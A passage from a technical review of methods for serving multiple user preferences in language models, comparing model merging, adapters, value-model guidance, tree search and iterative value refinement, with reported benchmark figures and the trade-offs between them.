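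Fully merged models are much harder to share between users. Fifty users with fifty preferences would need fifty sets of merged weights, or 700 gigabytes, and reading them would take 350 milliseconds per step. Rounding each user's preference to one of eleven settings would reduce these figures to 154 gigabytes and 77 milliseconds. Merging value models, as Xie and colleagues do, has the same problem. It saves passes when all users in a batch have the same preference, but each additional preference needs another merged value model.

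Adapters largely solve this. Each layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by weight matrices. If W is one of the original matrices, and D₁ and D₂ are the changes that two adapters make to it, then the merged layer computes

(W + λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂)x = Wx + λ₁D₁x + λ₂D₂x

The software can compute the three products on the right for the whole batch, then apply each user's merging coefficients λ. The result is exactly the same as running a separate merged model for each user. Two rank-64 adapters on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix add about 6% more arithmetic. This works only if the developer averages the adapters' full changes, because averaging their thin matrices separately gives a different model.

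Merging can therefore be efficient even in a mixed batch, if tuning used adapters. Each user can also have a separately trained adapter, since all users still share W. But each adapter takes up memory, and the GPU has to read every adapter in use at each step. PARM falls between these cases because only one small block in each adapted matrix depends on the preference.

### New weights on known objectives

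Guidance, merging, and a model that takes preference weights in its prompt all adapt to new weights almost immediately. Only training a separate model for each preference requires another training run.

Mudgal and colleagues give an example of why a developer might want to change the weight given to each value model after training. When they used a value model for helpfulness and harmlessness to choose among chunks, the answers also became longer. Adding a value model for length, with a negative weight, kept the answers close to their original length but lowered the win rate. A developer could try different weights to find an acceptable balance, whereas PPO, DPO or IPO would need a new training run for each attempt.

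New preference weights may still need a new guidance strength, γ. If a user puts all the weight on an objective whose values vary little between tokens, a γ that worked for a balanced mixture may be too small. Merging avoids this problem.

### A new objective

Suppose a developer already serves preferences for helpfulness and humour and now wants to add brevity. With explicit guidance, they need one new value model and a way to measure brevity. The existing value models stay as they are, because their estimates of average reward can be weighted and added to the new model's. Training the new model would take about 22 GPU-hours, according to Xie and colleagues.

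Rewarded Soups also needs just one new tuned model. Bone Soup is less convenient because each of its backbones is trained on a mixture of all the objectives. Adding a third objective changes every backbone's weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so following the method exactly means training all three backbones again.

The developer may be able to take a shortcut by keeping the two old backbones and training only a third, on weights of 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.2 for humour and 0.6 for brevity. The equations for the merging coefficients would still have a solution for every preference. But the mixtures would no longer be symmetrical, and a user who cared mostly about brevity would need a model extrapolated beyond the three backbones. The developer would have to test whether these extrapolated models write well.

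A single network that covers all preferences, such as PARM's value model or a language model that reads the preference weights from its prompt, usually needs retraining to take on a new preference.

The quickest option is to describe the new preference in words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, turn such a description into a score without training anything. The base model processes each candidate answer twice, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it. The score is the sum over the answer's tokens of

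log P(token | text) + γ × (log P(token | text, preference) − log P(token | text))

This is the formula for an implicit value model, with the prompted model in place of the tuned one. At γ = 1 it gives the ordinary probability under the full prompt. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 20, which strongly favours answers that the stated preference makes more likely. They scored complete answers or search branches instead of adjusting each token.

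In one example, a user who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study maths. The base model may suggest games anyway, because they are a common answer. The score is higher for suggestions whose probability rises when the prompt mentions the dislike, such as studying with others.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing the best of 16 answers in this way raised the result on a test of explicitly stated preferences from 67.0 to 74.1. Asking the same model to judge the 16 answers gave 69.0. A tree search guided by the new score reached 77.7. The same γ also worked on Llama 3.1.

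This method adapts quickly because it needs no training, but it takes a lot of compute to run, since the model writes 16 answers and then processes each one again without the preference. It also depends on the preference influencing the model's answers in the first place. When 100 turns of other conversation separated the preference from the question, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the score from 4.0 to only 5.6.

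### A new user with little data

Most people never state their preferences as weights or instructions, but they may have left a few reviews, questions or messages. Training a separate model for each user would take a lot of compute, and with so little text the model could easily overfit, meaning it would learn accidental details of the examples.

Ma and colleagues instead put part of the user's history in the prompt and train one small scoring network for everyone. For each training prompt, they sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and labelled each answer by how much its wording overlapped with what the user had written. They trained the network to predict these labels from the base model's hidden states. A new user needs no training and no labelled comparisons, because those hidden states already reflect the history in the prompt.

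They tested this on nine datasets, including headlines, tweets, answers to personal questions and explanations of recommendations. When choosing among 64 answers, the small network beat four general reward models on every dataset. The general models achieved at most 23% of the improvement that would come from always choosing the answer closest to the user's own text. An 8-billion-parameter reward model tuned for each dataset beat the small network on all nine, but required much more compute.

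More history generally helped. For tweets, the overlap score was 0.410 for users with fewer than ten past tweets and 0.446 for those with 50 to 99. But for headlines, the score fell for users with 100 or more past examples. The prompt held only three past headlines or tweets, so a longer history mainly gave the software more examples to choose from.

To check how much of this is personalisation, Ma and colleagues scored each user's answers in the recommendation datasets using another user's profile. The overlap score changed by at most 0.0008, so the scoring network had learned very little about individual users. They suggest that the base model had already used the profile when writing the answers, and that the network identified which answers resembled text a real user would write. For a new user, a few relevant examples in the prompt may therefore provide most of the personalisation.

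The same network can also guide a single answer, so the model doesn't have to write 64. When the base model's uncertainty passes a threshold, the software calculates which change in the hidden state would raise the predicted score and shifts the logits accordingly. This takes about as much computation as ordinary generation because it affected only 4% to 39% of the tokens. Averaged across headlines, titles, tweets and personal questions, the results were about as good as choosing the best of two to four answers. The gain was smaller for recommendations, and on the headline dataset alone the guided answers were worse than a single unguided one.

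All these results depend on word overlap, which is higher when the method correctly guesses the user's phrasing. A user might prefer a clearer answer to one that resembles their own writing, so the tests are stronger evidence that the method can imitate users than that users would be more satisfied.

### A new or closed base model

Developers often replace their base models, which makes the old tuned models and adapters obsolete because their weights belong to the previous model. A value model is a separate network, so it may still be useful after the change.

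Mudgal and colleagues trained value models with the smallest version of PaLM 2 and then used them to guide larger versions without further training. They used one larger model for answer length and another for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, the guided model did about as well as the strongest baseline, best-of-*K* sampling from the larger model. PPO, DPO and IPO would have required retraining the larger models.

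This is encouraging, but the models came from the same family. An explicit value model estimates the average reward of the old base model's completions, so its estimates will be wrong if the new model tends to finish the same opening differently. For example, a new model that is much better at maths might succeed from openings where the old one usually failed.

Rashid and colleagues want to remove this dependence. Their training method requires the score of each unfinished text to equal the highest score among its possible next tokens. Because this rule applies at every token until the answer ends, an unfinished text gets the reward of its best completion instead of the average.

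Such a score doesn't depend on any base model's probabilities, which should make it easier to reuse. But it ignores how likely the base model is to write the best completion. If guidance is weak, the model may write a promising opening and then finish it badly. The soft value approaches this score as the KL penalty approaches zero, so the score is best suited to strong guidance.

Han and colleagues showed that a value model can guide a closed model, which a company offers only through an online interface, if the interface returns enough information. For the home-search task with GPT-3.5, they collected the model's answers to 8,000 queries, recorded whether each one succeeded, and trained a 1-billion-parameter value model on these results. At each step, OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable next tokens with their log-probabilities, and the software chose the token with the highest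 combined score.

Guidance alone succeeded 27.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a worked example in the prompt and 84.5% for both together. Guidance is awkward to run because the software has to send back each chosen token before it can get the next set of probabilities, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about 100 requests.

Each method needs a different kind of access:

| Method | Access needed |
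|---|---|
| Best-of-K sampling | Finished answers |
| Choosing among chunks | A way to continue an unfinished answer |
| Token-level guidance | Probabilities of several next tokens, and a way to continue from the chosen one |
| REAR | Log-probabilities of a given answer under two prompts |
| Scoring from hidden states | The model's internal numbers |
| Retraining | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that supports the required training |
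| Model merging | The weights of every tuned model |

A fine-tuning service can produce a preference-specific model without revealing its weights, but the developer then can't merge that model with another. The service also might not let the developer supply a reward model or set the KL penalty.

Han and colleagues ran their test in 2024, and newer commercial models may not offer the same access. Providers can change what their interfaces return, and may offer token probabilities or fine-tuning for only some models. A developer who depends on either should check the documentation for the exact model before training a value model for it. With open weights, the developer can read the probabilities and hidden states directly and keep using the same version for as long as they like.

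## Does it help to do both?

A value model can steer a tuned or merged model in the same way as an untuned one. Xie and colleagues do this in their full method, Merge-and-Guide. They concluded from comparing fixed and merged models that each preference needs its own base model. But they consider merging alone too indirect, because a change in the weights must pass through the whole network before it affects the choice of words.

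The software first uses Bone Soup to build a merged base model for the user's preference weights μ. It then guides that model with value models for the same μ, choosing the token with the highest

log P_merged(token | text) + γ × V_μ(text + token)

where V_μ combines the values for the separate objectives. Take the user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% humour, and a dominant weight of *b* = 0.8. The base model is then 83% helpfulness backbone and 17% humour backbone, but the software mixes the value scores 70 to 30. The proportions differ because each backbone learned from a mixture of rewards, while each value model predicts only one.

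### Gains over merging alone

The table gives the hypervolume for each version, with the controllability score in brackets:

| Guidance added to Bone Soup | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Faithfulness and summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.873 (0.964) | 9.457 (0.982) | 2.563 (0.964) |
| Explicit, separate value models | 7.175 (1.000) | 10.952 (0.964) | 2.582 (0.945) |
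| Explicit, merged into one | 7.036 (1.000) | 10.088 (0.964) | 2.501 (0.982) |
| Implicit, separate value models | 7.118 (0.982) | 9.647 (0.964) | 2.636 (0.964) |
| Implicit, merged into one | 7.168 (1.000) | 9.654 (0.964) | 2.724 (0.982) |

Separate explicit value models raised the hypervolume by 4.4% for helpfulness and harmlessness and by 15.8% for helpfulness and humour, but barely raised it for the summaries. Humour probably gained the most because it was hard to tune for but easy to predict.

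The reward models used to compute these hypervolumes also supplied the training signal for both stages, so Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 evaluate the two assistant tasks. It compared answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, rating one quality at a time from 1 to 10. Bone Soup guided by merged explicit value models did better than Rewarded Soups across nearly the whole front. But GPT-4 didn't evaluate Bone Soup without guidance, so the improvement could have come entirely from better merging. The separate ratings also don't measure overall quality. GPT-4 was instructed to disregard harm when rating helpfulness and to disregard accuracy when rating humour.

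### One value model in place of several

Running a value model for every objective is slow, so Xie and colleagues also average the value models' weights according to μ and run the averaged model once per token. For implicit guidance, they merge the tuned models and leave the reference model unchanged.

Averaging weights works here for the same reason as it does with language models, as long as training has changed the weights only slightly. Suppose a value model has two weights, both initially 1, and multiplies them to score a token. Training for helpfulness changes the weights to (1.2, 1.1), which gives a score of 1.32, and training for humour changes them to (0.9, 1.2), which gives 1.08. The average score is 1.20. Averaging the weights gives (1.05, 1.15) and a score of 1.21, which is close to that average. If training had moved the weights ten times as far, to (3, 2) and (0, 3), the average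 score would be 3, but averaging the weights would give a score of 3.75.

The merged scores don't have to match the average exactly. If every difference between tokens' scores were half as large, doubling γ would make up for it. Errors in the ranking of tokens are more serious because no γ can correct them.

Xie and colleagues emphasise that merging the explicit value models reduced the hypervolume by only 1.9%, but this figure is for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reduction was 3.1% for the summaries and 7.9% for helpfulness and humour, where the merged value model gave only about 42% of the improvement that separate models gave. On the summaries, guidance with the merged explicit model gave worse results than no guidance.

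Merging the implicit value models by plain averaging gave hypervolumes of 7.022, 9.614 and 2.676, which beat separate implicit models only on the summaries. The merged version in the table has higher hypervolumes than the separate models on all three tasks, but it uses Bone Soup's merging method, which also helps.

Merging never lowered the controllability score and raised it in three of the six comparisons. Xie and colleagues suggest that a single network balances the objectives internally, so it responds more smoothly to a change in preference, while separate networks can produce conflicting signals. This is plausible, but the improvements are only one or two pairs out of 55, which is weak evidence for a general advantage.

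### Adding a beam search

Xie and colleagues also tried a beam search on the summary task, using a merged implicit value model. The search kept two or four partial summaries and extended them by five or ten tokens at a time. All five configurations raised the hypervolume from 2.676, the score for plain averaging, to between 2.796 and 2.933, but lowered controllability from 0.982 to 0.964 or 0.945. The largest reported gain is 9.6%, but it is 7.7% against the best version without a search, which scored 2.724. The configuration with the largest gain nearly doubled the run time.

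A search can easily raise the hypervolume while reducing control. It selects for a high weighted total, so it can choose a summary that gains a lot of quality but loses a little faithfulness. That loss can put the faithfulness rewards in the wrong order.

### Guiding a PPO model with its own value network

PPO trains a value network alongside the language model, and developers usually discard the value network afterwards. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept this network and used it to guide the tuned model. Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which helped the AlphaGo programs play Go at a superhuman level.

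Before choosing each token, the software runs a number of simulations. Each one starts from the current text and adds tokens until it reaches a text that the search hasn't evaluated yet. At every step it picks the token with the highest

Q + c × P(token | text) × √N(text) / (1 + N(text + token))

Q is the estimated value of adding the token, N is the number of earlier visits to a text, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours tokens that have a high probability under the tuned model but that the search has rarely tried. The value network scores the new text, and the software updates the averages for every text along the path. After the last simulation, the software is more likely to choose tokens with more visits.

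When a tuned GPT-2 Large had to continue negative openings in a positive way, PPO-MCTS raised its success rate from 52.4% to 86.7%. PPO-MCTS also made continuations less toxic, but it raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot only from 1.718 to 1.753. In human comparisons of the chatbot's answers, PPO-MCTS had a win rate five percentage points higher than PPO alone.

Training for 1,000 PPO steps instead of 100 raised the success rate on the positive-continuation task to 86.3%, about the same as with search. But the text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 4.12 under a separate language model, compared with 3.42 for search (lower is better). Adding search to a model trained for 500 steps raised success to 96.2%, so training and search together did better than either alone.

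The search used a lot of compute, though. Its 50 simulations per token took roughly 100 network passes, before any reduction from reusing earlier results. Best-of-*K* sampling is therefore a fairer comparison than a single PPO answer, and it reached 72.2% when the reward model was used to select the answer.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the value network without a search. The tuned model supplied a shortlist, and the software sampled from it according to the values, ignoring the tuned model's probabilities. Success on the positive-continuation task fell to 62.5%, and the chatbot's reward fell to 0.895, well below that of PPO alone. Ordinary guided decoding also uses the tuned model's probabilities, so these results don't show that it fails.

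The PPO-MCTS experiments also don't show whether the language model needed tuning, since they didn't apply the search to an untuned model. Han and colleagues provide evidence that tuning may be unnecessary. In their summary tests, adding a tree search to PPO helped only a little, and an untuned model with value guidance still won 57% of the comparisons.

To equalise computation, Han and colleagues limited the search to 11 simulations per token, with 20 candidates at each step. The search therefore couldn't evaluate all 20 candidates, whereas their method scored every one. In the positive-continuation task, cutting both simulations and candidates from 50 to 10 had reduced success from 86.7% to 79.0%. Han and colleagues' comparison favours guiding the untuned model at that computing budget, but a longer search might have changed the outcome.

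### When the value model learned from another model

A value model can be accurate for one language model and wrong for another. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer 50% of the time when it starts with opening A and 40% of the time with opening B, while the merged model does so 60% of the time with A and 80% with B. A value model trained on the reference model's answers will prefer A, although the merged model does better with B.

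Unfamiliar text causes a separate problem. A tuned or strongly guided model writes openings that were rare in the value model's training set, so the scores may be unreliable even if the value model still predicts the right quantity. Strong guidance can cause this without any change to the base model's weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that accuracy on the base model's own text doesn't guarantee accuracy on guided text.

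PPO's value network was trained on text from the model it guides, which reduces both problems. But in Merge-and-Guide, the explicit value models estimate reward for the reference model's completions, while a merged model generates the answer. The mismatch also changes with the user's preference, because each preference has a different merged model. The mismatch may have limited the gains from guidance, but Xie and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the value models were on merged models' text.

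In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues address unfamiliar text by having the guided model write up to a random point and the base model finish the answer. The value model learns from the part the base model wrote, so its training includes answers with openings that guidance produces. Its target is still the reward of the base model's completions, as the formula for the soft value requires.

*Transfer Q Star* (2024) instead uses completions from an already tuned language model to estimate the best achievable value, because an untuned model's completions may understate what good guidance could achieve. The available model may have been tuned for a different reward, so the method also has to allow for that difference.

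### Retraining on guided text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, retrain the value model on complete guided answers. Their method, iterative value refinement, works as follows:

1. The base model writes four answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The value model learns to predict those rewards from unfinished answers.
3. The value model guides the base model at γ = 2 as it writes new answers.
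4. The value model trains again on the new answers and their rewards.

The value model's training target gradually changes from the reward of unguided completions to the reward of guided ones. This suits strong guidance better, because the value of an opening then includes the effect of later guidance. But it makes the value model more dependent on the guidance strength used in training, and the model still predicts average reward rather than the soft value.

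In multi-turn conversations, a 1-billion-parameter value model guided Llama 3 8B through a beam search over chunks. The average reward was about 2.8 after one round of training, 3.1 after two, and 3.15 after three. Han and colleagues' method reached about 2.7.

The second round also gave the value model more data, which could explain some of the gain. But in a separate test, going from four to five answers per prompt helped only a little, so extra unguided answers probably wouldn't have helped as much. On summaries, retraining raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3, so its benefit varies between tasks.

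GPT-4 compared each method's conversation answers with the unguided model's. It preferred the refined method's answers 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 68.5% for Han and colleagues' method. The refined method also did better than earlier guidance methods under strong guidance. In the summary test, it earned a reward of about 3.5 at a token-level KL divergence of 0.8. The earlier methods stayed below 3.2, and their results got worse once the divergence passed 0.4.

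Other results from the same paper suggest that a mismatch isn't always harmful. Liu and colleagues trained a value model on text from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to guide Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The reward rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 12.8 respectively, so the model that supplied the training text had no special advantage.

They also tested safety against prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The aligned model was safe 92.9% of the time without guidance, 96.1% with a value model trained on its own answers, and 97.5% with one trained on an unaligned model's answers. The difference between the two value models is small for a test with 200 prompts, but it could be real, because the unaligned model's answers included more unsafe ones for the value model to learn to recognise. A value model needs examples of both good and bad answers, and a well-tuned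 model may produce too few bad ones.

The experiments did not include iterative refinement with merged models. Retraining a value model for each preference would be the simplest approach, but it would lose the speed of merging. A developer could instead train one value model on answers from many merged models and give it μ as an input, because the same opening may have a different value for each merged model.

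### Does stacking count the same reward twice?

In the ideal case, it does. Exact guidance at strength γ multiplies the tuned model's probabilities, which are already proportional to P_ref × exp(reward/β), by exp(γ × reward), so the exponents add:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × exp((1/β + γ) × reward)

With β = 0.2 and γ = 5, the total strength is 1/β + γ = 5 + 5 = 10. Tuning alone with a penalty of 0.1 would give the same model. This holds exactly only if the guidance uses soft values calculated from the tuned model's completions.

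The user's priorities stay the same if both stages use the same preference weights. For the 70/30 user, each stage contributes 3.5 for helpfulness and 1.5 for humour, so the totals are 7 and 3, which is still 70/30. If the guidance weighted the objectives equally, it would contribute 2.5 for each, and the totals would be 6 and 4, or 60/40. Guidance can therefore correct a base model built for a slightly wrong preference.

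Errors in the reward also count twice. In this example, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to correctly rated answers by 148 with both stages and by about 12 with tuning alone. The best γ for an untuned model may therefore be too high for a tuned one.

Implicit guidance can repeat the first stage almost exactly. Xie and colleagues reuse the same tuned models in both stages, and if the software merges them with the same coefficients each time, the formula becomes

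P_merged × (P_merged / P_ref)^γ = P_ref × (P_merged / P_ref)^(1 + γ)

In *Decoding-time Realignment*, Liu and colleagues use the same formula to imitate a smaller KL penalty. The 2% to 6% improvements from merged implicit guidance might therefore only show that the original tuning was too cautious.

Explicit guidance is less likely to just repeat what training already did, because it comes from a separately trained network. It can recover reward that an early-stopped training run missed, or correct some of the error from averaging weights. The humour results fit this explanation, since separate explicit value models raised the hypervolume by 15.8% and separate implicit ones by only 2.0%. In PPO-MCTS, search produced more fluent text than longer training did at about the same success rate, so it didn't just duplicate the effect of longer training.

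Xie and colleagues don't report the guided models' KL divergence from the reference model, so some of the models' gains may come from moving further from the reference. To separate this effect from that of guidance, a researcher could compare a guided merged model with an unguided one that was tuned at a smaller penalty and has the same KL divergence.

If the extra strength proves useful, a developer can build it into a single model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reproduce the next-token probabilities obtained by mixing a reference model's logits with a tuned model's. The new model then needs only one pass per token. The developer can repeat the process with the new model in place of the tuned one. In the ideal case, two rounds of guidance at γ = 1 would lower a KL penalty of 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.05. Each round would also increase the effect of any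 errors in the reward.
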